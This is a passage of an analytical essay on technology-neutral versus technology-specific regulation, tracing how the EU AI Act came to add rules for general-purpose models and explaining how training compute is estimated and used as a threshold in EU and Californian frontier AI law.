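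This argument needs a limit, because almost any established industry can describe a new competitor as a threat to something valuable. It is convincing when its supporters can name a protection that people used to have and explain how the new design removes it. The rule must also fit the protection that was lost. If it covered only cookies, a website could recognise browsers by another method, and its readers would be no better off.

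A neutral test can also lead to different duties for different technologies. Maxwell and Bourreau describe how European regulators assess competition in the same way on all kinds of telecom networks, but may then require access for competitors only on copper networks.

### Four questions for judging a departure from neutrality

Crootof and Ard leave to later work a fuller account of how to choose between neutral and specific rules. Madison's 2021 review in Jotwell describes their framework as more a tool for understanding than a method for judging particular cases. The debate still suggests four questions that a legislature could ask before departing from neutrality, though none of these scholars sets them out in this form.

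1. Is there an objective difference in risk?
2. Is a workable functional test available?
3. How quickly will the chosen marker stop tracking the risk?
4. Who can revise the rule, and how fast?

The difference in risk has to concern the harm the law is meant to prevent. Novelty alone is not enough, and Dickinson is right that fraud is still fraud when the swindler uses a new tool. But motorcycles, cars and tractors pose different safety and pollution problems, and Crootof and Ard think regulators will generally do better with separate rules for each than with one rule for all motor vehicles.

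Even a real difference may not justify naming a technology if officials can test for the harm directly. The town of Ossining, New York, requires people who use leaf blowers to be courteous and take reasonable steps to limit the impact. Crootof and Ard contrast this with an ordinance that bans noise above 50 decibels at night, whatever the source. The noise limit is both more neutral and much clearer, so legislators do not always have to choose between neutrality and certainty. Rwanda's drone regulations also set a safety threshold and let companies experiment with ways of meeting it. Such a rule might require a drone to be able to stop within a certain number of seconds, which an inspector can check before anyone gets hurt. A technical marker becomes more attractive when the direct test is expensive or unreliable, or when it can reveal the danger only after the damage is done.

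The technical feature a rule uses as a marker of risk may stop tracking that risk because the technology changes or because companies redesign their products to stay outside the rule. The rule then misses risky products or covers low-risk ones, and companies may avoid a better design because the rule covers it. Training compute, the marker in the frontier AI laws, could stop tracking risk for either reason.

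How long a marker needs to work depends on how quickly someone can change the rule. A slow legislature can safely use a marker that will work for twenty years, but a marker that will work for only two needs an agency to update it or a fixed timetable for review. American copyright law, for example, bans circumventing the technical locks that protect works, but every three years interested parties can ask for exemptions. By the time Crootof and Ard wrote, fourteen classes of works had received them. Many scholars consider this process seriously flawed, so a timetable does not guarantee a good review.

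The choice of who revises the rule carries risks. Maxwell and Bourreau suggest that industry codes, or standards that companies develop with regulators, may work better than direct commands. Such codes and standards can be updated quickly, but the companies that must follow them also help to write them. An agency is more independent, though it may lack staff, and if Dickinson is right about procedure, its rules can become very hard to change.

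A technology-specific rule is unjustified without a relevant difference in risk, and usually unnecessary if there is a good functional test. If the risk does differ and there is no good functional test, the choice depends mainly on whether someone can revise the rule's marker before it becomes misleading.

### Elevator operators as a test case

Some laws, including a provision of New York's labour law, still require every elevator to have an operator, or at least to accommodate one. Crootof and Ard write that these laws addressed important concerns about safety and worker protection when people had to operate elevators by hand, but are now an anachronism.

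The original difference in risk was real, since a mistake at the controls could leave the car between floors or set it moving while a passenger was stepping out. The law could also have used a functional test, requiring that the car stop level with the floor and stay still while its doors were open. An inspector could have checked both. At first this would have changed little, because a building with hand-operated elevators would still have needed a trained operator to pass the test. Once automatic controls could pass it, the building could have done without an operator.

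The laws used the wrong marker. They applied to elevators in general, although the danger came from manual control. They also relied on legislatures to notice when elevators were no longer manually controlled, and some legislatures have still not repealed them.

Dickinson lists the elevator among the inventions that people feared and then legislated about, and these leftover elevator statutes seem to support him. They also support Ohm's argument for specific rules, because a law that covered only hand-operated elevators would have lapsed by itself as those elevators disappeared.

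## Why the EU AI Act added rules for models to its rules for uses

The elevator laws took decades to become outdated, but the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act ran into trouble within nineteen months. In April 2021, the Commission proposed to regulate AI according to what people use it for. In November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything. The legislature responded by adding separate rules for general-purpose models, despite protests from companies and governments that the Act was never meant to regulate technology.

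### The Commission's 2021 design

The Commission wanted a definition of AI that would last. In a presentation of the proposal, Scalzo, a Commission official, said the definition should be as neutral as possible so that it would cover techniques not yet developed. The proposal's recitals, which appear in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, therefore called for a functional definition, like the one in the final Act.

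But the proposal also had a list of techniques, and software counted as AI only if its developers had used at least one of them. The list included machine learning, reasoning from encoded logic and knowledge, and statistical methods. Scalzo said the list was meant to provide legal certainty. The Commission could have updated it without a new statute. The proposal was close to the mixture of abstract and concrete rules that Koops recommends, but the final Act has no such list.

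The Commission's proposal regulated AI systems according to their use. It banned a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities. It set demanding requirements for high-risk uses, which in the Act include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). A company that sells a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and ensure it is accurate and secure. Some other systems, such as chatbots, only had to meet transparency rules, and the proposal placed few duties on the rest.

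Whether a system was high risk would depend mainly on its "intended purpose", which officials would find in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that advertised software for ranking job applicants would in effect classify that software as high risk.

### Systems without an intended purpose

A system that can do many things has no brochure that names a specific use. The member states' governments noticed this early. In November 2021 the presidency of the Council, where they negotiate, circulated a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It stated that general-purpose AI systems had no intended purpose as the Act used the term, and that selling or using one should not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

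This fit the Commission's design, because a system without a purpose could not belong to a risk class. It also meant that the Act would impose no duties for the most versatile systems, which probably seemed unimportant when few people had used one.

ChatGPT made this position much harder to defend. According to Meyers and colleagues, it undermined the proposal's assumptions that an AI system has a specific purpose and that the company selling the system also controls the model inside it.

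### From the developer to the hiring tool

Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it. A small software firm uses the model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a warehouse operator buys the tool. After a few months, someone notices that the tool ranks people lower if they have a gap in their employment history, many of whom are women who took time off to raise children.

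The hiring firm is in the best position to test for this fault, because it can run the same CV with and without the gap and compare the ranks. The developer could do this too if it knew about the tool, but it may have thousands of customers and little idea what most of them are building. The firm can't inspect the training data, though, so it may not be able to tell whether the fault comes from the model's training or from the firm's own instructions.

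Either company might be able to fix the fault. The firm can rewrite its instructions, remove the dates before the model reads the CV, or fine-tune the model. If the model picked up the pattern in training, these repairs may hide the fault in some cases and leave it in others, and only the developer can change how it trains the next version. A fix by the developer would also help other customers whose products have the same fault.

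Under the 2021 design, the firm that sold the hiring system was responsible because the system had a high-risk purpose. Meyers and colleagues describe how system builders and model developers both tried to avoid this responsibility. The builders said they could not answer for risks that came from somebody else's model, while the developers said they could not answer for risks that arose only once somebody had put their model into a particular system. In the hiring example, both seem to have been partly right.

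Meyers and colleagues think the original framework could have worked if the system provider had stayed responsible, wherever it got its model. The hiring firm would then have had to get the information it needed by contract, but a small firm has little power to make a large developer answer its questions.

The final Act keeps the hiring firm responsible but gives it a claim to help. The developer must supply documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. The two companies must also agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the developer will provide. (Developers of open-source models below the strictest tier need not supply the documentation, but the Act does not exempt them from the written agreement, which is a strange combination for someone who gives a model away to strangers.)

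If the warehouse operator uses a general chatbot instead of the tool to rank the CVs, the operator may become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate, unless it has clearly stated that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. By contrast, a clause in Skype's terms of use could not exempt it from telecom law.

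Meyers and colleagues also point out that, after the sale, developers of ordinary general-purpose models have no duty to monitor how their models perform in use or to report serious incidents. The Act also doesn't require these developers and the firms that build on their models to tell each other about such incidents. The hiring firm would have to rely on what it had negotiated in the written agreement.

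### The dispute of 2023

By 2023 the Parliament and Spain, which then held the Council presidency, wanted stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models, as people then called large general-purpose models. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), these rules would have included red-teaming (testers trying to make a model misbehave) before release and external audits afterwards.

In September, CCIA Europe (2023) and fourteen other industry associations urged the negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of general-purpose AI, not the underlying technology. They complained that both the Parliament and the member states had departed from the Act's original technology-neutral approach.

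In November, Italy, France and Germany, the three largest member states, joined the opposition with an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wrote that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in the application. They rejected a two-tier approach for foundation models and wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. A sanction system could follow if developers repeatedly broke the codes. A Parliament official told Euractiv that this was "a declaration of war".

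The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported that the three governments also appealed to technology neutrality. Their paper does not use the term, although its argument is much the same. DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023), published on 27 November with the support of five other industry associations, appealed to the principle explicitly. It argued that a technology-neutral Act should regulate uses according to risk, whatever type of technology a company employs. It added that the proposed criteria for "high-impact" models had no clear link to the risk of the systems built on those models.

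Both the governments and these associations supported some rules for models. The governments wanted a mandatory "model card" for each foundation model, describing its capabilities and limits, with details such as the number of parameters and the results of security tests. DOT Europe and its co-signatories asked for a formal mechanism for developers to share such information with the companies that deploy their models. Both proposals went beyond a law that regulates only applications, because developers would have to do these things before anyone had chosen a use. The remaining disputes were about how strict the duties should be, who would enforce them, and whether some models should have more duties than others.

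Commercial interests also played a part. Verfassungsblog attributes the governments' position to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral, two European companies that develop foundation models. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate applications rather than technology if it wanted to be among the world's best in AI. An earlier idea was to bind only the largest providers, most of them American. According to The Decoder, the three governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less because the rules did not apply to them.

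Supporters of model rules replied that some risks arise before anyone chooses a use. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* calls general-purpose systems a dual-use technology, since criminals could use them to write phishing messages or code for ransomware. No company sells a system with either as its intended purpose, so a law based on declared purposes does little to address these risks. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that an Act without rules for foundation models would be a historic failure.

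Supporters of the model rules could also have argued that their position was neutral. A firm that trains its own small model on past job applications can inspect the training data, but a firm that builds on another company's model cannot. If both firms have the same duties, applicants may be less protected when the second firm's tool is used, because that firm lacks the means to fulfil its duties. This case fits Hildebrandt and Tielemans's argument that equal protection sometimes needs a technology-specific rule.

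### The compromise

In late November, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the Commission had proposed a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. The negotiators reached a political agreement in December. All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training data and respect EU copyright law. They must also document the model and give instructions to the companies that build on it, though open-source developers are generally exempt from these two duties.

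The Act sets additional duties for models with "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale risk attributed to the most capable general-purpose models. It identifies these models mainly by training compute. Developers must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems.

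The three governments did not get their way on the tiers but kept part of their preferred method, because developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. DOT Europe was disappointed and called the agreement a significant departure from the Act's risk-based approach.

### Did the model rules make the Act more durable?

Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, examined whether neutrality had helped the Act to keep up with technology. The study analyses nine policy documents:

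- the final Act and the Commission's 2021 draft
- the Commission's published questions and answers, a Parliament web page and a draft of the code of practice
- the three governments' paper
- statements by DOT Europe and its co-signatories, the Center for Data Innovation, and a group of civil society organisations

Ojanen asked how each document presented neutrality, what purpose it gave the principle, and whether it equated neutrality with durability. Ojanen then assessed the Act on three features: a scope that can cover new technology, an ability to anticipate risks, and lasting enforcement.

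The documents largely treated neutrality and durability as one idea, but groups meant different things by it. Companies emphasised leaving room for innovation, while civil society groups wanted the law to keep protecting people's rights as technology changes. Ojanen thinks both used the principle to support their own interests without defining it.

Ojanen's main finding is that the Act benefited from departing from technology neutrality. Its broad definition of an AI system helped it cover new technology, but so did its specific rules for general-purpose models. Ojanen believes the Act would have been "severely outdated" without those rules. On this view, a law's durability depends on whether its provisions widen or narrow its reach as technology develops.

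Reading policy documents is a suitable way to study how people argued about neutrality, though the selection is a little loose. Ojanen describes all nine documents as referring explicitly to neutrality or to future-proof law, but the three governments' paper uses neither term. It comes closest in a remark that standards can adapt to future developments. Reading policy documents also cannot show how long a law will last. The claim about durability rests on Ojanen's own assessment. Ojanen counts an open scope as part of what makes a law durable, so a provision that widens the scope makes the law more durable almost by definition.

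Widening a law's scope does not necessarily make it last longer. Adding fax machines, for example, would not have extended the life of a 1990 telephone law. The model rules make the Act more durable only if they also help it deal with products its drafters did not have in mind.

AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, are an early test of how the Act handles new kinds of product. The European Commission's service desk for the Act explains that the law does not define agents, but that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system. The existing terms could therefore cover agents without an amendment. Meyers and colleagues argue that an agent that works by itself on changing tasks doesn't fit neatly into either the high-risk category or the model rules, and that much of its risk depends on how someone deploys it. Even if the Act covers agents,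 it may well impose the wrong duties on them.

Ojanen may also overstate how outdated the Act would have been without the model rules. The hiring tool would still have counted as a high-risk system, since the definition covers it whichever model it uses. The Act would have had a serious gap, with no duties for the model's developer and little control over general models whose users never declare a high-risk purpose, but its rules for listed uses would have remained intact.

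The Act's record is still short. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the July 2026 changes the first formal amendments since the Act's adoption. They particularly affect the rules for uses. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date on which the rules for most of the listed high-risk uses start to apply, so the hiring firm's main duties have not yet begun. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* says the amendments also ban more practices.

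The postponement is little evidence of whether the rules will last, because they have never applied. Lewis Silkin links the amendments to difficulties in implementing the Act and a wish to reduce its burden. The new prohibitions are more relevant, because they show that legislators may have to update a list of uses too.

Other scholars doubt that a law about AI can last. *LLMs meet the AI Act* warns that legislators may have to revise the law too often as the technology advances, and says the Act has had this problem from the start. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* argues that rules meant to last unchanged are structurally inadequate for AI, and recommends rules designed to adapt. Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2025), in *Implications of Regulating a Moving Target*, point out that the Act already relies on flexible instruments such as voluntary codes and further acts by the Commission.

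If the Act lasts, these instruments may be a bigger reason than either its neutral or its specific provisions. Ojanen also says the Act is only potentially durable, depending on enforcement, and worries that the Commission can amend parts of it without a full parliamentary debate. The finding that the model rules widened the Act's reach is convincing, but the finding about its durability is a forecast.

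### Harm that depends on context and harm that does not

Harm depends on context, which is a better argument for regulating only uses than the appeal to neutrality. The effect of the hiring tool's fault depends on what the warehouse operator does with the ranking, so nobody could discover it by testing the model alone. A low rank may make no difference to an applicant if a recruiter reads every CV anyway, but she may lose the job if the operator automatically rejects the bottom half.

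A developer that has to remove such risks in advance must guess how people will use its model. It may spend a lot on testing for uses that never occur, or restrict the model for everyone. A rule about hiring, by contrast, applies where the harm occurs. It also protects applicants when an employer ranks them with a simple program that contains no general-purpose model.

Meyers and colleagues add that rules for separate layers of an industry can favour one way of organising it. The Act assumes a chain that runs from the model's developer to the system's provider and then to the deployer, but a product may combine several models, and developers may train one model on the outputs of another. They therefore want the law to be neutral about how companies divide the work, unless there is a good reason not to be. They accept that giving one company the main responsibility before a product goes on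 sale can be useful, so they object to rigid roles more than to all duties for developers.

The argument from context holds for unfair hiring but not for every kind of harm. A use-based law needs someone to declare a purpose that the authorities can hold them to. An extortionist who has a model write ransomware declares no purpose, and the police can usually act only after the attack, if they can find him. The developer may be the only party that a regulator can reach beforehand. Context still affects the damage, which depends on how well the victims have protected their computers. But the developer does not need to know who will ask for ransomware to test whether the model can write it.

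This reply supports requiring developers to test for abilities that a user who hides his purpose could put to dangerous use. The hiring example supports a duty to inform the companies that build on a model, which even the three governments accepted. Neither argument justifies holding the developer responsible for a warehouse operator's decision to reject half its applicants unread. There is also no reason to require expensive safety tests of every general-purpose model, since many would be little help to an attacker. The legislature therefore needed a way to identify the dangerous models before anyone used them.

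## How training compute is counted and why lawmakers chose it

The EU and California both identify these models by training compute. The threshold is 10^25 operations for the EU's strictest tier and 10^26 for a frontier model in California. Developers estimate the total rather than count each operation, and the result depends partly on arithmetic and partly on which work the rules treat as training.

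### Estimating the number of operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used an estimate that has since become standard:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. If the model trains on the same text twice, its tokens are counted both times.

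The 6 comes from the two passes the computer makes for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 2N operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. This takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, because the computer has to trace the error back to both the parameters and the intermediate values they acted on.

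A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the EU's line and far below California's. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 42 trillion tokens needs

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (42 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is just above California's line. With 41 trillion tokens it would be just below.

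The European Commission's guidelines (2025) offer this formula for some large language models. They also let developers calculate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved. One of the guidelines' examples uses a chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that it achieves half of that. Ten thousand such chips running for 28 days would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the same as the first model above. If they achieved only 40 percent of their top speed, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, and the model would fall below the EU's threshold.

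Developers may estimate training compute by any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent, and they must document their assumptions. All operations count equally regardless of numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by using less precise arithmetic.

The 6ND formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because their models mostly read 1,024 tokens at a time. But by their formula, the omitted computation equals the counted computation once the passage is twelve times as long as the model is wide, where width means how many numbers represent each token inside the model. For a model 10,000 numbers wide, that happens at 120,000 tokens. The European Commission seems to have miscopied the condition for ignoring this computation. A footnote in its guidelines compares the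 length of the passage with the number of parameters instead of the width, and any model with billions of parameters easily meets that condition. A developer that trains mostly on very long documents could follow the footnote and report far too little computation, unless its model uses a newer way of relating tokens that needs less computation.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of its network into many sections, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a design in which shared experts process every token and the others process only the tokens routed to them. The largest model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, according to Raschka's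 *Percent Active Parameters per Token*.

For these models, N must be the number of active parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists GLM-5, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, with 744 billion parameters (40 billion active) and 28.5 trillion training tokens. The correct estimate of its training compute is about 6.8 × 10^24, below both thresholds, but using the total number of parameters would give 1.3 × 10^26, above both.

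The mistake is easy to make because the EU guidelines define the number of parameters in their formula as the total, but they offer the formula only for dense models. The maker of a mixture-of-experts model has to use either the hardware method or the guidelines' more general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

### What the EU and California count

Training usually starts with pre-training, a long run on general data. The developer may then fine-tune the model or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Some of the training data may be synthetic, meaning a model produced it.

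The law article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU and California both count more than that. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the online collection of AI laws AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Under the broader EU guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from listed exceptions.

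| Work | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 line | California statute |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | Need not count | Not mentioned |
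| Safety tests and failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |

The European Commission counts compute more narrowly for its lower threshold of 10^23, which helps to identify general-purpose models. It includes only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, so it excludes compute used to generate synthetic data.

The exceptions are large. The research group Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for only a minority of the compute that AI companies spend on research and development. The guidelines leave out experiments that only teach engineers something, even if what they learn makes the next model much better. They also leave out the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell that data from other public text. Under this wording, a developer could apparently lower its compute total by publishing the synthetic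 data it generated.

The compute used to generate synthetic data can push a model over California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, and the developer got them by having an older model of the same size generate ten trillion tokens and keeping the best tenth. Generating tokens requires only the forward pass, so this took 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 8 × 10^24. If the developer has to count these operations, the total is 1.04 × 10^26, and the model is a frontier model.

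The EU's rule would count all ten trillion tokens, because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. California's wording doesn't settle the matter. The developer could argue that producing data is not part of the training run, and the state could reply that the run needed the data.

DeepSeek V4-Pro is close to the EU's threshold. Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling tools, puts the model's training data at 32 trillion tokens. With 49 billion active parameters, the model would have used about 9.4 × 10^24 operations in training, so another 6 or 7 percent would take it over the threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, wrote that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to pre-training compute and had added up to 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model.

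How a developer combines models can also affect the count. According to Kili Technology, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in different domains and merged their abilities by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of others. Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train the specialists need not count in that case, but it does count if a developer averages their parameters instead. Suppose the specialists took 10 percent as much compute as V4-Pro's pre-training. Averaging would put the finished model at 1.03 × 10^25, above the threshold, while distillation could keep it below.

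Heim and Koessler would avoid much of this by counting only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, that later training uses little compute by comparison, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that constant recounting would be a burden. The second argument is weaker now, because Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that the leading labs are focused on scaling up reinforcement learning and that major gains in capability come from it. The wider counts in both laws account for this later training better, although developers will find them harder to apply.

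### From compute to capability to risk

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk in three steps. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, meaning they predict their data better. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks.

The step from compute to loss has the best evidence. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of very different sizes and found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, provided that the developer also chooses a suitable model size and has enough data. In this relationship, known as a scaling law, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about -0.05. Ten times the compute, which is the difference between the EU's threshold and California's, therefore lowers the loss by about 11 percent.

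The curve describes only a particular range of experiments. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models because different experimental conditions can produce different slopes.

A model's performance also depends on how its developer divides compute between parameters and training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that developers should increase the two in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. A compute threshold would have treated the two models the same, even though Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests and beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points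 on one broad exam of academic knowledge.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that it is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model for longer because it will be cheaper to run. The model with 100 billion parameters in the first calculation was trained on 200 tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio, the same compute would have trained a model with about 316 billion parameters on 6.3 trillion tokens.

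The relationship between loss and capability is less regular. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored almost nothing on arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. But a nearly correct sum doesn't help a user who needs the right one, and the same may be true of nearly working code for an attacker. Heim and Koessler add that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though for some of these the trend reversed with further scaling. Improvements after pre-training can also raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The link between compute and capability has recently weakened further. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that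 GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

The weakest step is from capability to risk. If two models are equally able to write ransomware, the one that anyone can download is more dangerous than the one available only through a service that watches for misuse. The risk also depends on how many people want to attack, whether AI helps them more than it helps the defenders, and how well hospitals and companies cope when an attack succeeds. Greater capability can even lower some risks, since a better model may make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick. Nobody has a curve for harm like the one Kaplan and colleagues drew for loss, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler thought it impossible to say whether greater capability raises or lowers risk overall, because the data did not exist.

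### The practical case for compute

Compute also has advantages that have little to do with how well it predicts danger. The European Commission thought it infeasible to list exactly which capabilities make a model general-purpose. It also valued compute for combining model size and the amount of data in one number, which avoided the need for a separate threshold for each. The Commission still called compute an "imperfect proxy" and left room to change its approach.

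Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, because large runs need thousands of chips, which companies plan and pay for in advance. The European Commission therefore expects a developer to estimate its compute before the large pre-training run starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the 10^25 threshold. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep track of its compute in case the total rises. A regulator can learn about a model this way before anyone has used it, which it could not do with a threshold based on the number of users.

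Compute is also hard to manipulate. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might avoid regulation by lowering its model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable. But using less compute with the same method makes the model less capable. Better methods reduce the compute needed for the same ability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion.

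Outsiders can partly check a developer's figure for training compute. A company that rents out computing power knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model or the data. Heim and Koessler pass over the limits of this check rather quickly. A developer that uses its own data centres has no outside provider whose records could be checked. Even a provider may not be able to tell a final training run from a failed experiment, which the EU doesn't count, so its records are better for showing that a total is too low to matter than for establishing the exact figure.

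Finally, large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. According to a statement in the California Legislature's analysis of Senate Bill 53, companies at the 10^26 level spend hundreds of millions of dollars. A California State Assembly committee analysis also describes the bill as aimed at the largest developers of the most powerful models. But the protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the computing a dollar buys keeps doubling about every two years, a run of 10^26 operations will cost about a tenth as much after seven years.

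California wrote several of these practical concerns into its statute. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it has to consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute should work as a first filter and should not decide which safeguards a model needs. They accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Because it is crude but easy to apply, they think it should trigger duties that cost relatively little, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results, which are better evidence of the danger but take much more work to produce, should then determine the expensive safeguards. A regulator may require some precautions at the start based on compute alone, but it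 should be able to lift them if they prove unnecessary.

Other areas of law already use thresholds to trigger risk assessments. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and carries out a fuller risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess the risks they pose to society once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

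The news outlet Transformer defended the same two-stage approach in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, after California's governor questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations. It argued that without a filter, every new model would need tests for dangerous capabilities that are too expensive for many startups, though not for the largest companies. It added that most of this testing would be wasted on models that almost certainly lack such capabilities.

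The argument is weaker for dangerous models below the compute threshold than for harmless models above it. Developers of the harmless models pay for some tests that find nothing, and the matter can end there, but the dangerous models never get the later and better tests. Heim and Koessler reply that most AI rules should not depend on compute anyway. They would regulate discrimination in hiring according to how the AI is used, apply copyright and privacy rules to general-purpose models of every size, and leave criminal law and liability for harm as they are. This is a good answer for the warehouse operator's hiring tool, but it is much less help against a small model that can write ransomware.

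## Which models and companies the frontier AI laws cover

The EU treats high training compute as evidence that a model is among the most capable, and the developer may dispute that conclusion. California, New York and Illinois make compute part of the definition, so a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model under their laws even if it performs badly. These states also use the developer's revenue to decide how much it must do, which the EU does not. A company can therefore have extensive duties in Europe and none in California for the same model.

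The EU and California rules already apply. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

### General-purpose models in the EU

A developer has duties under the AI Act once it puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. The legal test is the model's generality, and the Commission's guidelines treat using more than 10^23 operations to train a model as only an indication of it. A language model with 17 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would slightly exceed that figure, at about 1.02 × 10^23 operations.

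In exceptional cases, a model below the figure may still be general enough to count. Courts also do not have to follow the guidelines, so a developer whose model is just under 10^23 has a good argument that it is not covered but cannot be certain.

The duties at this level mostly concern information, and none of them requires the model to reach a particular level of safety. An annex to the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, number of parameters and energy consumption.

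### The presumption at 10^25

Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a model in the stricter tier, for models with systemic risk, if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a more advanced one.

Nobody could apply such a test before training starts, so the Act adds a legal presumption. It treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as having high-impact capabilities unless the developer disproves this.

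A model can be presumed to have high-impact capabilities without meeting the definition of them. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.3 × 10^25 operations in late 2026, and the model does clearly worse than the leading models on every benchmark. It has no high-impact capabilities under the definition, but it stays in the strict tier unless the company persuades the Commission that it doesn't belong there.

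Article 52 lets the company contest the classification in the notification it owes the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so evidence that the model lacks those capabilities should be enough. The guidelines suggest evidence such as actual or predicted benchmark results. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission does not expect to accept many such arguments.

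The Commission can also move a model into the strict tier when its training compute is below 10^25. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
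- the kinds of input and output the model handles
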